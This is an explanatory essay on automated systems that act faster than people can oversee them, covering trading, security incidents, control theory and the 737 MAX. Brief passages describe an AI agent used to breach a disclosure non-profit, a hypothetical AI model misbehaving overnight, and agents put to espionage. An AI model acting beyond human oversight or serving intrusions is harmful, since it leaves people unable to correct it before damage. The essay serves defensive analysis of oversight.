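# Automated decisions carried out at machine speed, and failures that outrun human control

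## What it means for a machine to carry out its own decisions

Some automated systems act on their own decisions without waiting for a person. For example, when a share-trading program receives a new price from the exchange, it checks the price against its rules and, if they call for a sale, sends the order. The exchange's computer then finds a buyer and completes the sale. All of this can take less than a thousandth of a second, so the shares are sold before the trader responsible for the program can read about the order on her screen.

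"Decision" here means that a rule, a formula or a trained model picked one of several possible actions, and implies nothing about thought. In electronic enactment, the system then carries out its decision directly, by sending an order, blocking a machine or firing an interceptor, with no human step in between.

A program that carries out its own decisions differs from one that gives advice. One trading program might place a sell order itself, while another applies the same rules to the same price and displays "sell" to a broker, who places the order. Both programs can make the same mistakes, but a broker who doubts the advice can prevent a loss by ignoring it. Similarly, security software that reports a suspicious laptop to an analyst gives advice, while software that cuts the laptop off from the network carries out its own decision. The distinction has little to do with intelligence, since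 a thermostat carries out its own decisions and a chess computer whose moves a person copies onto a board only gives advice.

When machines carry out their own decisions, the result is usually harmless and often useful. Problems arise when an action is hard to undo and the next one follows before anyone has looked at the first.

### How long people take

The human decision loop is the time people need to notice a problem, decide what to do and carry out the decision. Noticing often takes longer than deciding, which is the part people tend to think of.

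A person's fastest response is a simple reaction, which means making one fixed movement when a signal appears. Woods, Wyma and colleagues (2015), in *Factors influencing the latency of simple reaction time*, asked 1,469 adults in New Zealand to press a button whenever a bull's-eye appeared on a screen. The average response took 231 milliseconds, or 213 after the researchers subtracted the delays of the monitor and the mouse. They estimated that detecting the bull's-eye took about 131 milliseconds and moving a finger took the rest. Other large studies that they list found averages from 233 to nearly 400 milliseconds. The volunteers had practised, knew that the next bull's-eye was at most a couple of seconds away, and had only one button to press. People in a real emergency don't have these advantages, so a quarter of a second is the least time they should be expected to need.

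Trading programs react far faster than that, in microseconds (millionths of a second). A program that needs 100 microseconds for each reaction could act more than 2,000 times in a row while one of those volunteers pressed the button once. *Financial black swans driven by ultrafast machine ecology* (2012) identified 18,520 abrupt jumps and drops in share prices between 2006 and 2011, with the crashes lasting less than 650 milliseconds. Someone with a finger already on the right button might have acted near the end of one. Speed may not have been the only cause. *Ultrafast Extreme Events* (Henrichs, Heckens and Guhr, 2025) compared such episodes in the US stock market across several years and found that liquidity, the supply of willing buyers and sellers, played the dominant role. It also argues that algorithmic trading makes it extremely difficult to step in and steady a market.

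Network rules come next on the scale. A security company can send a new blocking rule to its customers' machines and have it take effect within seconds.

An operator's judgement takes minutes, even when the operator is alert and on the spot. *Normal Accidents*, Charles Perrow's sociological study of industrial disasters (1999, first published in 1984), describes a tanker that scraped a submerged wreck near New Orleans. Oil seeped into the pump room and then into the hot engine room, where it evaporated and exploded. Several minutes passed before the crew knew they had a fire. They then turned water hoses on it, perhaps without realising that oil was burning, and the water spread the oil.

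Organisations can take hours to understand a failure and respond to it. At the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in Pennsylvania in 1979, according to the encyclopedia entry *Accidents, Normal*, someone who had just arrived worked out what was wrong about two hours into the accident, when much of the core was already close to melting. *Deployment corrections* (O'Brien, Ee and Williams, 2023), a proposal for how AI companies should handle emergencies, describes a hypothetical AI model that starts to misbehave at one in the morning. The security team understands the problem by five, while the chief executive is asleep, and the team's leader has to order the shutdown from a written playbook. The four-hour delay seems plausible, but it is invented and so isn't evidence of how long a real response would take.

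One hour is 36 million times as long as 100 microseconds. The amount of harm done in that gap also depends on how fast harm accumulates, which requires separate, simple formulas.

### In the loop and on the loop

A person is in the loop if they must approve each action before the system takes it, and on the loop if the system acts by itself while they watch and can intervene.

The two arrangements fail differently. Requiring approval in advance delays every action by the time a person takes to assess the situation and decide. That delay is acceptable for a bank loan, but it makes approval useless against a missile thirty seconds away. Approval can also become a formality. Someone who has two seconds to approve an action and no way to check the information behind it contributes very little to the decision, despite being nominally in the loop.

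A person who monitors the machine doesn't slow it down, because it acts without waiting and the person can only correct it afterwards. The correction helps if enough time separates the first bad action from the serious harm. A price crash that lasts 650 milliseconds is over before the person can intervene.

One job can contain both arrangements. A fund manager approves the sale of a large holding, and a program then breaks the sale into thousands of small orders and chooses when to place each one. The manager is in the loop for the overall sale but at best on the loop for the individual orders. A sale of roughly this kind preceded the "flash crash" of May 2010, when US share prices collapsed and rebounded within minutes. Saying that "a human approved it" therefore means little unless it is clear which action the human approved.

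### Why opponents push towards speed

If people supervise fast systems poorly, the obvious remedy is to slow the systems down. This often works where nobody is competing, but it puts a system at a disadvantage against faster opponents.

The best-known account of why comes from John Boyd, an American fighter pilot who spent his retirement developing a general theory of conflict from the lessons of air combat. He presented it as a briefing, in many versions, and the 1987 version was published after his death as Boyd (2018), *A Discourse on Winning and Losing*. In his theory, each side in a conflict runs through a loop of four steps. It observes, orients itself (makes sense of what it has observed using what it knows and expects), decides, and acts. The action changes the situation, and the loop starts again.

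Boyd advised running at a faster tempo than the opponent or, better, getting inside the opponent's loop. Suppose that one side completes its loop in two seconds and the other needs five. By the time the slower side acts, the situation it is responding to no longer exists. It observes again, finds that nothing matches its picture, and has to reorient while the faster side moves once more. Boyd expected the slower side to become confused, overreacting to some things and missing others. He thought a side could cause this by shortening its own loop or lengthening the adversary's. For example, an intruder who deletes the records of what he did on a network slows the defender without becoming any faster himself.

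Readers of Boyd disagree about how much speed matters. The blog post *Speed versus Quickness* works through an artificial example in which the side with the slower loop keeps the initiative because it understands its opponent better and so controls the pace. On this reading, orientation is by far the most important step. That is a fair correction for generals, but it probably matters less in markets and networks. Programmers there have written much of the orientation into software beforehand, and rivals often work from similar information, so a difference in speed can decide the outcome.

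The slowest part of an automated system is usually the person who approves its decisions. A firm that requires human approval in its trading system adds at least a quarter of a second to every trade, a long delay when its rivals don't require approval. *Financial black swans* describes a billion-dollar arms race among financial companies to reduce their reaction times towards the limit set by the speed of light. Hammond, Chan and colleagues (2025), in *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI*, expect the same pressure on AI agents, meaning AI systems that carry out tasks by themselves. They argue that agents that act autonomously and adapt as they go will have competitive advantages over systems with humans in the loop. This is a forecast, and it should hold best where the reward goes to whoever acts first. Someone who uses an agent to plan a kitchen has no reason to mind if it pauses for approval.

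A program made fast enough to outpace competitors can also, unintentionally, act before its own supervisor can respond. The supervisor sees a situation that has already changed, and his correction comes too late for the problem it was meant to fix.

### Wiener's warning

This worry predates electronic trading. In *Some Moral and Technical Consequences of Automation*, published in *Science*, Norbert Wiener (1960) challenged the reassuring assumption of his day that people can interfere at any time with a machine they have made. Wiener, a mathematician at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, had founded cybernetics, the study of control and communication in machines and animals.

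Wiener argued that people who are in charge of a machine in theory may be too slow to control it in practice, even if the machine is no cleverer than its makers. Machines already act much faster than people within a limited range of tasks, so people may not understand what a machine is doing until it has finished. Criticism that depends on this understanding then comes too late to change anything. Wiener compared this to a driver whose car hits a wall before he can react to what he sees.

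He added that the power to stop a machine is not enough, because people also need the information to know when to use it. He compared an operator without that information to a patient with ataxia, whose muscles work but who falls because he can no longer sense where his limbs are. The danger arises when a machine's action is "so fast and irrevocable that we have not the data to intervene" before it is over.

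Another of his examples shows that the machine's pace matters relative to that of the people who check on it, even when it doesn't act in milliseconds. If a bottle factory is programmed for maximum output, its owner may go bankrupt on unsold bottles before he learns that he should have stopped production six months earlier.

Wiener's remedy was to make quite sure beforehand that the purpose put into the machine is the one people really want. This is good advice, but it doesn't protect against faulty software, which a trading firm may install even when it knows exactly what it wants. Wiener's evidence was also thin, consisting mostly of analogies, folk tales and programs that had learned to beat their programmers at checkers, though his reasoning about time is sound without it.

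### Perrow's tightly coupled systems

Perrow studied real accidents and asked why some technologies seemed to produce disasters out of trivial faults. He explained this with two properties. A system is interactively complex when its parts can affect one another in ways its designers never planned and its operators cannot see. It is tightly coupled when, in his words, "processes happen very fast and can't be turned off", and when nobody can isolate the failed parts or keep the system running safely another way.

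Tight coupling is the property that matters for machine speed. In Perrow's account, the processes of a tightly coupled system cannot wait for someone to attend to them, their steps come in a fixed order, only one method reaches the goal, and there is little slack in supplies, equipment or staff. Most importantly, designers have to build in buffers and substitutes beforehand, whereas people in a loosely coupled system can often improvise them. A university that loses a lecturer can find another or move the class, but if a program wired directly to a stock exchange has no preset limit on the size of its orders, nobody will have time to add one in the half-second when it is needed.

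Operators under these conditions can do harm as well as good, because for a while they do not know what the problem is. The accident at Three Mile Island resulted from four failures, each of which the staff could easily have handled on its own. Together they produced instrument readings that were correct but misleading, and the operators made matters worse by following their training.

Perrow is best known for concluding that systems with both properties will sooner or later have a major accident whatever their operators do, so he called these accidents "normal". Many people who study safety reject this. Proponents of a rival school, High Reliability Theory, argue that training, learning from experience and a commitment to safety at every level can keep dangerous systems safe. In Perrow's own theory, normal accidents are rare, and *Accidents, Normal* concedes that Bhopal and Chernobyl were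 not among them, because people had made large, avoidable mistakes.

That dispute does not affect the narrower claim about coupling, that when processes cannot wait, recovery depends on what someone prepared in advance. Coupling can also be changed. In Perrow's account, air traffic control became safer as better organisation and technical improvements loosened its coupling. Designers chose to connect the trading program directly to the exchange, and they could have put something in between.

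### Failure and compromise

Harm at machine speed can begin with a failure or a compromise. A failure is harm from a fault, a wrong input or an unforeseen interaction, with no adversary in control. A compromise is an adversary's control over a system, its inputs or the channel through which it receives updates. A false reading in a missile defence system is a failure if it comes from a broken sensor, but a compromise if an enemy deliberately sends it, even if nobody has altered the software.

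In the SolarWinds attack, cited by O'Brien et al., intruders took over the update process of a widely used software product and used it to send malicious code to thousands of users. The customers' machines were working as designed when they installed the update from a trusted supplier.

The distinction between faults and attacks matters because attackers can plan. A faulty program repeats its mistake from whatever hour it starts, often obviously enough to set off an alarm, while an intruder can wait for a holiday weekend. O'Brien and colleagues point out that patient attackers can space out their actions so that defenders never connect them. A limit that catches almost every fault may therefore do little to stop an attacker who knows what it is.

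In the first minutes, a faulty update and an intruder's control of the update channel can look the same to the person at the screen, but the right response may differ. The usual fix for a faulty update is to send out the previous version, but if an intruder controls the channel, the fix has to go out through it too.

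## How much harm builds up before people can act

The harm that an automated system does before people stop it depends on how fast the harm grows and on the length of the human decision loop, T, which has three stages:

T = time to detect + time to decide + time to take effect

Detection lasts from the first harmful action until a person sees a sign of trouble, so it continues if a warning appears on a screen no one is watching. Deciding lasts until someone with authority gives an order, and includes working out whether the sign is real, what is causing it and what losses a shutdown would bring. The last stage lasts from the order until the harm stops, which can take a long time even if the order is a single click, for example when a repair has to reach thousands of machines.

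Security teams already time their work in much this way. *Let the dominos fall SOC and IR metrics for ROI*, a guide from the security vendor Darktrace, lists separate average times for detection, triage, understanding, containment and remediation. Triage and understanding are parts of deciding, and containment is when the order takes effect. Remediation mostly means repairing damage that has stopped growing, so it falls outside T.

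### Protection has to outlast the response

Winn Schwartau, an American security consultant, gave a simple condition for safety in his book *Time Based Security* (1999):

P > D + R

P is how long the protection holds against an attacker, D is the time to detect the attack, and R is the time to react. Schwartau's R includes both the time to decide and the time for the response to take effect, so D + R is the same as T.

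For example, an American safe rated TL-15 resists 15 minutes of work with ordinary tools. If an alarm rings at the first touch and a guard arrives ten minutes later, the money is secure. If the guard takes twenty minutes, the thief has five minutes with the safe open. A door that holds a minute longer would help as much as a guard who arrives a minute sooner.

Computer networks are harder to rate than safes because a single unknown flaw can reduce protection time (P) to zero. Schwartau therefore advised defenders to concentrate on detection time (D) and reaction time (R), which they can measure in a drill. If P is zero, the attacker has free access to the system for the whole of D + R.

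The condition can show when a defence has become too slow, even if the defence itself has not got worse. Under the security industry's "1-10-60 rule", defenders should detect an intruder within one minute, investigate within ten and remove the intruder within sixty, which makes 71 minutes if the stages follow one another. The security company CrowdStrike measures "breakout time", the time between an intruder's first entry and the move to a second machine. Breakout time is roughly the P of every machine except the first. According to a Russian news article, *Скорость автоматизированных атак растёт* ("The speed of automated attacks is growing"), the average was 1 hour 58 minutes when CrowdStrike introduced the measure in 2018. It has since fallen to 29 minutes, and the fastest case took 27 seconds. A team that took the full 71 minutes would have removed the average intruder of 2018 47 minutes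 before the move to a second machine, but would now finish 42 minutes after it.

Schwartau's condition also applies to faults if P is the time between the first bad action and the first serious harm. How much people lose when they miss that deadline depends on how the harm grows, which the condition doesn't cover.

### Harm at a steady rate

The simplest case is harm that builds up at a constant rate r. The total loss is then

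L = rT

In a hypothetical case, a faulty trading program loses $10,000 a second. Its supervisors need 60 seconds to notice, 180 seconds to decide and 60 seconds to make the stop take effect. The total delay, T, is 300 seconds, so the firm loses $3 million. Real losses can be much faster. In 2012, the American trading firm Knight Capital lost about $460 million in 45 minutes, or roughly $170,000 a second.

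If the firm in the example can bear a loss of at most $500,000, quicker supervisors won't be enough. Even if they noticed the fault instantly, the firm would lose $2.4 million. If they also decided instantly, it would still lose $600,000 while the stop took effect.

The firm could instead limit how fast the program is able to lose money. Turning the formula round gives the highest rate it can allow:

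r = Lmax/T

Lmax, the largest tolerable loss, is $500,000, so the cap is $500,000 divided by 300 seconds, or about $1,667 a second. Alternatively, the firm could leave the rate at $10,000 a second and ensure the program stops within 50 seconds. That stop has to be automatic, because the supervisors need 60 seconds just to notice the problem.

Capping losses is hard because a program often can't measure its losses until later, so the firm has to cap something it can count, such as orders. If one bad order can lose at most $500, a limit of three orders a second caps losses at $1,500 a second. The limit must cover all the firm's programs together, because ten copies that each send three orders a second can lose ten times as much. Losses also speed up if the program's own orders push prices against it, so the firm should base the limit on the worst rate of loss it expects rather than the average.

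The cap also slows the program down when nothing is wrong, which creates pressure to raise it. O'Brien and colleagues recommend limiting how often customers can use an AI model as one way to reduce the scale of an incident. They describe a hypothetical company that raises its hourly limit because customers ask it to. Agents that used to stall a few minutes into each hour become practical, and people soon use them for political destabilisation and industrial espionage. The company then restores the old limit.

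### Harm that spreads

A fault or an intrusion that copies itself grows faster and faster, because each affected machine goes on to affect others. If the number of affected machines doubles every d seconds, starting from N0, then after T seconds it is

N = N0 × 2^(T/d)

Suppose the supervisors from the trading example face a fault that starts on one machine, and the number of affected machines doubles every 10 seconds. This example is also invented, but the Slammer worm of 2003 at first doubled about every 8.5 seconds. The supervisors notice the fault after a minute, when it has reached 64 machines, and then take three minutes to decide what to do. If the company has 100,000 machines, the fault reaches all of them after about 166 seconds, less than two minutes into that decision.

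The formula only describes the early part of an outbreak. It gives nearly 17 million machines by the end of the decision, but the actual spread slows as it runs out of machines to reach. The early part is usually what matters, because a stop would still save most of the fleet. It is also when the problem is hardest to see. Sixty-four machines out of 100,000 is less than 0.1 per cent, and someone could easily mistake them for ordinary breakdowns.

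A larger fleet gives the supervisors very little extra time. With ten times as many machines, the fault would reach them all only 33 seconds later. Slowing the spread, which works like a cap on the rate of loss, is much more effective. If the fault doubled every 30 seconds instead of every 10, it would have reached only 1,024 machines by the end of the full five-minute loop.

Doubling also makes average response times misleading. Suppose that each outbreak starts with one machine and doubles every 10 seconds, and that a team stops half its outbreaks after 60 seconds and the other half after 120. The average response takes 90 seconds, which would correspond to 512 affected machines. But the fast responses end with 64 machines and the slow ones with 4,096, so the average outbreak affects 2,080, and nearly all the affected machines are in the outbreaks stopped late. If the team reports only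 its mean time to containment, one of the measures in Darktrace's list, readers could underestimate the average damage by a factor of four.

### Corrections that arrive late

In the cases so far, people stopped the process completely. Often they can't or don't want to, so they try to correct it instead. Pilots do this when an aircraft pitches up, and traders do it when they sell off a position that has grown too large. But a correction based on old information can make things worse.

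Control engineers study this with an equation for x, the distance between a system and where it should be:

dx/dt = ax(t) − kx(t−τ)

The left side is the rate at which the error changes. The first term on the right makes the error grow in proportion to its size, so without correction it doubles every d = 0.693/a seconds. The second term is the correction, which has strength k and is proportional to the error τ seconds earlier, because observing the error and responding takes that long.

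The correction has to be stronger than the growth, so k must be greater than a. But if k is too large, the system overshoots its target, because the error may already have shrunk by the time the correction arrives. The next correction is also late and overshoots further. The same thing can happen when someone adjusts a shower that has a long pipe between the tap and the head.

Usable values of k therefore have an upper limit as well as a lower one, and the range between them shrinks as the delay grows. If the delay is half a doubling time, k can be anything from 1 to about 3.9 times a. At one doubling time the range is 1 to about 1.7 times a, and at 1.3 doubling times it is 1 to about 1.2 times a. When aτ reaches 1, no value of k works.

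The proof starts from the highest usable k, where the error swings back and forth for ever without growing or shrinking. Substituting a steady swing of frequency ω into the equation gives a = k cos(ωτ) and ω = k sin(ωτ), and dividing the second by the first gives tan(ωτ) = ω/a. At the first such limit, the angle ωτ is between zero and a right angle. The tangent of such an angle is always larger than the angle (measured in radians), so ω/a is larger than ωτ, which means aτ is less than 1. As aτ approaches 1, the angle shrinks to zero and the highest usable k falls to a, which is also the lowest usable k.

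The delay must be less than d/0.693, or about 1.44 times the doubling time d. An error that doubles every 10 seconds must therefore be corrected within 14.4 seconds. The supervisors' five-minute loop is about twenty times too slow, and they could not make up for the delay by choosing the size of the correction more skillfully.

This result assumes that the growth rate and the delay are constant, that the error can go in either direction, and that each correction depends only on a single old reading. The equation suits an aircraft's pitch better than a count of infected machines, which can't fall below zero. A correction that also uses the error's rate of change can tolerate a somewhat longer delay. One that uses an exact model to predict the present from the past can in theory tolerate any delay, but its mistakes grow at the same rate as the error it is correcting, so a small inaccuracy in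 the first reading becomes about a thousand times larger over ten doubling times.

"Respect the Unstable", a lecture that the control engineer Gunter Stein gave in 1989 and published in 2003, is a readable introduction to such limits. Stein's examples include the Chernobyl reactor and the X-29, an experimental aircraft so unstable that it could fly only with constant computer correction. He stresses that real controls have limited strength. A rudder, for example, can turn only so far. Once the error is too large for the strongest available correction, the system cannot be recovered, even if the correction is well designed and arrives on time.

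The limit on delay doesn't apply to a complete shutoff, because a shutoff removes the growth instead of balancing it, in effect setting a to zero. Nobody has to choose its strength or know how large the error is, and it can't overshoot. If it comes late, more harm will have built up, but the harm will still stop growing. For this to work, the shutoff must reach every part that is still doing harm, and the system must be safe when it is off. A trading program usually meets both conditions. Some of the software on an aircraft in flight may also meet them, but the aircraft as a whole doesn't.

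### How long security teams have taken

On 21 September 2026, intruders broke into the Dutch Institute for Vulnerability Disclosure (DIVD), a mostly volunteer organisation that looks for software flaws and warns the people who can fix them. The intruders used two previously unknown flaws in its ticketing software and left much of the work to an AI agent. Help Net Security's *AI agent used Zammad zero-days to breach Dutch vulnerability disclosure non-profit* (2026) quotes DIVD as saying that this gave them full control of the server "in seconds".

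DIVD took 19 minutes to detect the intrusion, 19 hours to prepare a first response and another 9 hours to contain the attack, according to a second-hand account in the Russian article. The institute's own response team, DIVD CSIRT, dates the case from 22 September and still lists it as open, but its public list gives no timings. It is unclear what counted as a "first response", so the team may have taken smaller steps earlier.

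If the timings are roughly right, detection took about one per cent of a loop that lasted more than 28 hours. Instant detection would have saved DIVD 19 minutes, while halving the time spent preparing the response would have saved more than nine hours. The Russian article uses the case to argue that organisations should time each stage of their defence separately, and the figures support that, because a defender who measured only detection would have thought DIVD was doing well.

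The 19 minutes may make detection look faster than it usually is. DIVD called the attack "loud and very very messy", and the agent had interfered with its own eavesdropping by guessing passwords at the same time. A quieter intruder might have gone unnoticed for much longer. DIVD said that dividing its network into separate parts and the work of its staff after detection had limited the damage. The network was already divided when the attack began, so that protection did not depend on how quickly staff acted.

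Some of the work done in the 19 hours could probably also have been done beforehand. O'Brien and colleagues advise AI companies to decide in advance which events should trigger a response, what the response will be and who may order it. This shortens the decision stage without requiring anyone to think faster in an emergency.

The US Department of Homeland Security lost time deciding whether it had a problem. TechRadar's *Hackers breached DHS after alarms were twice ruled 'false positives'* reports that analysts twice dismissed alerts about an intrusion into the department's information-sharing network. The intruders installed back doors, stole files of credentials and deleted logs during the roughly three weeks before the department declared a breach on 4 June 2026.

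Analysts have reason to doubt an alert, because most alerts in a large network are false, and treating each one as a breach would mean shutting the network down every day. The stages of the loop also affect one another. A more sensitive alarm detects a breach sooner, but it also gives more false alarms, so people take longer to believe it.

The last stage can be slow because of how an organisation has set up its systems. The Russian article cites a VentureBeat Intelligence survey of 89 organisations that use or are testing AI agents. Those that gave each agent its own digital identity were almost twice as likely to say they could withdraw its access within minutes. When agents share a key, blocking one may also lock out other systems and staff, which makes people hesitate. These are the organisations' own estimates, and a drill might show that withdrawing access takes longer.

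A quick shutoff can also cause harm. When intruders entered the systems of EasyEquities, a South African investment platform, in November 2026, its owner says it immediately closed their original entry point. It also disconnected the affected servers, and customers could not trade for about a week. According to Head Topics' *EasyEquities Cyber Attack Forensics Delayed by Insurer Protocols*, executives blamed much of the delay on a procedure that their insurers required before forensic specialists could start work. The executives had an interest in blaming someone else, but they also admitted that replacing the platform's security keys was complex and had been a blind spot. People who expect a week's outage will take longer to order a shutdown, so a slow recovery from one incident can delay that decision in the next.

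### What Boeing expected of pilots

Designers built the Boeing 737 MAX around an assumed pilot response time. Its MCAS program pushed the nose down when a sensor showed it pointing too steeply into the oncoming air. MCAS acted without pilot input and relied on one sensor at a time. On two flights the sensor gave false readings, and the resulting crashes killed 346 people.

In its safety assessment, Boeing had considered the possibility that MCAS would activate by mistake. The US National Transportation Safety Board found, in a recommendation report in September 2019, that the company had assumed pilots would recognise the problem and immediately counter it with the ordinary controls. A year later, the US House of Representatives' transport committee put the assumed response time at four seconds in its final report. The committee also disclosed that a Boeing test pilot had taken more than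 ten seconds to respond in a simulator in 2012, and had judged the result catastrophic.

The pilot's response time matters because MCAS moved the horizontal tail at a steady rate of about 0.27 degrees a second, up to 2.5 degrees at a time. A pilot who responded after four seconds would face a little over one degree of unwanted movement, while one who took ten would face the full 2.5 degrees. If the pilot corrected the movement and the sensor was still wrong, MCAS started again five seconds later.

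Boeing's simulator tests had also made the problem easier to recognise than it was in flight. According to the safety board, the tests reproduced the movement of the tail but not the broken sensor that would cause it. In flight, a broken sensor also set off the control column's shaking, which warns of a stall, and messages that the airspeed and altitude readings disagreed. The pilots had to work out which of these signs mattered while flying the aircraft, and Boeing had not explained MCAS to them.

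In October 2018, the crew of Lion Air Flight 610 countered MCAS more than twenty times during a flight of about eleven minutes before losing control of the aircraft. The day before, another crew had flown the same aircraft with the same fault and a third pilot in the cockpit. They switched off the electric motor that moved the tail, which cut off MCAS, and landed safely.

After the accident, Boeing reminded airlines of those switches, and the crew of Ethiopian Airlines Flight 302 used them in March 2019. By then MCAS had pushed the nose down, and the aircraft was flying very fast. The switches stopped the motor from moving the tail any further but did not undo the movement it had already made. The first officer tried to turn the tail back by hand and reported that it wasn't working. The electric motor then came back on, MCAS activated again, and the aircraft crashed six minutes after take-off.

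## How faster traders see prices before slower ones

A computer that reacts in microseconds can still act too late if its information is old. This happens constantly in the American stock market because the same price reaches different traders at different times. The time between a faster trader receiving a new price and a slower one receiving it is called a look-ahead window. It typically lasts about a thousandth of a second, far too short for a person on the losing side to notice or respond to.

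### How a new price reaches the public

The United States has 17 stock exchanges, and a share listed on one can usually trade on the others. Each exchange keeps its own list of waiting orders. On each list, the highest price a buyer will pay is the bid, and the lowest price a seller will accept is the offer. The highest bid and the lowest offer across all the exchanges make up the national best bid and offer (NBBO), which most investors think of as the price.

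The exchanges' computers are close together. *Engineered Simultaneity* (Borrill, 2026) lists three groups of data centres in northern New Jersey that house nearly all of them: the New York Stock Exchange (NYSE) and its sister exchanges in Mahwah, Nasdaq's exchanges in Carteret, and most of the rest in Secaucus. Two central computers, called securities information processors, calculate the national best bid and offer (NBBO) and publish it on the consolidated feed. The one in Mahwah covers shares listed on the NYSE and the regional exchanges, and the one in Carteret covers shares listed on Nasdaq.

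Suppose a buyer on Nasdaq, in Carteret, raises the bid for a share listed on the NYSE. Nasdaq's computer adds the order to its list and sends the new bid to the processor in Mahwah, 56 kilometres away, which takes about 280 microseconds over optical fibre. The processor compares the bid with those from the other exchanges and works out the new NBBO. *How Rigged Are Stock Markets?* (Bartlett and McCrary, 2016) gives an average of 450 microseconds for this step between 2014 and the middle of 2016. The result takes another 280 microseconds to reach a subscriber back in Carteret, who therefore learns of the new bid about a millisecond after it appeared in the same town.

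Traders can get prices without waiting for the processor by buying direct feeds from the exchanges. The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates the market, requires only that exchanges send each price to the processor no later than to these subscribers. Exchanges also rent out space beside their own computers, a service called co-location. Traders who buy every exchange's direct feed can calculate the NBBO themselves by finding the highest bid and the lowest offer. They can learn of a price change at an exchange in the same building within tens of microseconds.

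Bartlett and McCrary measured the public feed's delay using the processors' records, which since 2015 have shown when an exchange changed a quote and when the processor handled it. For the 30 companies in the Dow Jones index, the lag averaged about 1,130 microseconds between August 2015 and June 2016. An average person takes nearly 200 times as long to react to something they see. Borrill notes that the public feed has become faster since then, but data must still travel to Mahwah and back, however fast the processor is.

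Traders who use direct feeds also see different prices at the same moment. A price change in Carteret reaches a computer in Secaucus before one in Mahwah, so two traders with the best available equipment briefly have different NBBOs, even though both calculated them correctly.

### A trade inside the window

Large investors often place orders in dark pools, private trading venues that don't display the orders waiting in them. Many of these orders have no fixed price and follow the midpoint of the NBBO. Suppose a pension fund has an order to sell 1,000 shares at the midpoint, in a dark pool that takes its prices from the consolidated feed. The public quote is $10.00 bid and $10.02 offered, so the fund's order rests at $10.01.

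Buyers on one of the exchanges then take all the shares on offer at $10.02 and bid $10.02 for more. The next offer is at $10.04, so the true midpoint is now $10.03. A fast trader sees this on the direct feeds. Before the public feed updates, he buys the fund's 1,000 shares in the dark pool at the stale price of $10.01 and sells them on the exchange at the new bid of $10.02, making $10 before fees.

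The fund loses more than the trader gains. At the correct midpoint the fund would have received $10,030, assuming a buyer came along, but it received $10,010. The trader keeps only half of the $20 difference because he sells at the bid instead of waiting for a buyer at the midpoint. He also takes a small risk that someone else will reach the $10.02 bid first and leave him holding the shares, though he would have bought them cheaply.

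The fund in this example lost money without any malfunction or break-in. The dark pool used its normal price feed, and the fund sold at the published midpoint, as it had asked to. The fund's supervisor would see an ordinary sale on the screen. To discover the loss, she would have to compare records from several exchanges afterwards, microsecond by microsecond, and she probably wouldn't bother for $20.

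### How often the feeds disagree

Ding, Hanna and Hendershott published an early measurement of these gaps in 2014. For 24 shares over 16 trading days, they compared the public NBBO with one they had built from direct feeds, as a computer in Secaucus would have received them. The two differed several times a second, usually for one to two milliseconds. Their data left out the NYSE's exchanges. They also estimated that a fast trader could have made up to $32,000 in one day from Apple shares. Bartlett and McCrary point out that this estimate assumed every off-exchange trade took place during a gap.

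Tivnan, Dewhurst and colleagues (2019), in *Fragmentation and inefficiencies in US equity markets*, used a much larger sample, covering every quote and trade in the 30 Dow Jones companies during 2016. Their data came from a single point in Carteret, so one clock timed both kinds of feed. This avoided the false gaps that can appear when two clocks disagree by a fraction of a millisecond. They counted more than 120 million "dislocation segments", stretches in which the public feed and the combined direct feeds showed different best prices. That comes to about two every three seconds for each company. They estimated that a little over half lasted long enough for a well-equipped trader to have a realistic chance of using them.

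About 22 per cent of all trades took place while the feeds disagreed, which seems a lot for gaps this short. According to papers from the trading firm Knight Capital, which Tivnan and colleagues cite, the feeds were out of step for at most about 23 seconds in a trading day, but 30 per cent of the day's value typically changed hands in those seconds. Trades and gaps coincide because trades move prices. A burst of buying uses up the shares on offer, the offer price rises, and the feeds differ until the public one catches up.

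These counts show that look-ahead windows are common, but not how often anyone profits from one, because a fast trader can profit from a gap only if someone has left an order at the old price.

### Races at a single exchange

Fast traders also compete when they all receive the news at the same time. Futures on the S&P 500 share index trade near Chicago, while funds that hold the same shares trade in New Jersey. When the futures rise, every fast firm in New Jersey learns within moments that the funds on offer there are now too cheap. The firm that posted those offers tries to cancel them, and its rivals try to buy before it can. The exchange processes messages one at a time in the order they arrive, so a lead of a few microseconds decides who wins.

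Economists call this latency arbitrage. The term also covers trades against slow public feeds, like the one against the pension fund. But the races would continue even if every trader received every price at the same instant, because one message would still have to arrive first.

The races are difficult to study because ordinary market data omit the losers' failed attempts to buy or cancel, which don't change the list of waiting orders. Aquilina, Budish and O'Neill (2020), in *Quantifying the High-Frequency Trading "Arms Race"*, used a British financial law to request the London Stock Exchange's complete message records, which include these failures. The records covered the 350 largest British companies over nine weeks in autumn 2015.

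The average company among the largest hundred had 537 races a day, or about one a minute. The winner most often beat the first loser by 5 to 10 microseconds, a gap so small that in about 4 per cent of races the exchange's computers processed the messages in the wrong order. Six firms won 82 per cent of the races. In nine races out of ten the winner traded at the stale price, and in the rest the firm that had posted the price cancelled it in time.

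An average race was worth about £2, but together races were worth roughly £60 million a year in Britain. Aquilina and colleagues extrapolated this to about $5 billion a year for share markets worldwide. That is a large extrapolation from nine weeks of data at one exchange, and it relies on a close relationship between race profits and trading volume in London that may not hold in markets with different rules. On the other hand, it leaves out currencies, government bonds and futures, which also trade on electronic exchanges.

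Investors pay for the races indirectly. A firm that offers to buy and sell all day expects to lose some races, so it covers the losses by widening the gap between its buying and selling prices. Aquilina and colleagues calculated that eliminating the races would reduce investors' cost of trading by 17 per cent. They accept that the amounts are too small to matter to an ordinary household, though not to large investors.

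Borrill points out that London has no NBBO, so the $5 billion is an estimate of the cost of rewarding whoever arrives first, not of the profit from slow public feeds in America.

### The dispute over what slow feeds cost

Michael Lewis's *Flash Boys* (2014) popularised the charge that the American market was "rigged" in favour of fast traders. In a later version of their study, Bartlett and McCrary tested the part of this charge about slow public prices. They examined $3.7 trillion of trades in the Dow Jones companies, all made at the public national best bid or offer (NBBO). Weighted by size, about 97 per cent of these trades happened when the public NBBO matched one calculated without delay.

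Bartlett and McCrary then imagined a trader with no delay who took every stale quote worth taking. In eleven months he would have made $14.4 million before the cost of closing his positions, or about 0.4 cents for every $1,000 traded. The races in London cost about ten times as much, roughly 4 cents per $1,000. When they searched for actual pairs of trades that could have taken a stale price and immediately locked in a profit, Bartlett and McCrary found only about $264,000 worth.

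They compare the $14.4 million with about $37 billion that traders could have earned from the ordinary difference between bid and offer, which they put at a penny a share. The $37 billion looks like a mistake, because a penny a share comes to that much only if the shares cost a dollar each. At an average price of, say, $50, the total would be about $740 million. That is still about fifty times what the stale quotes were worth, so their conclusion still holds that firms must have had better reasons than slow public feeds to spend so heavily on speed.

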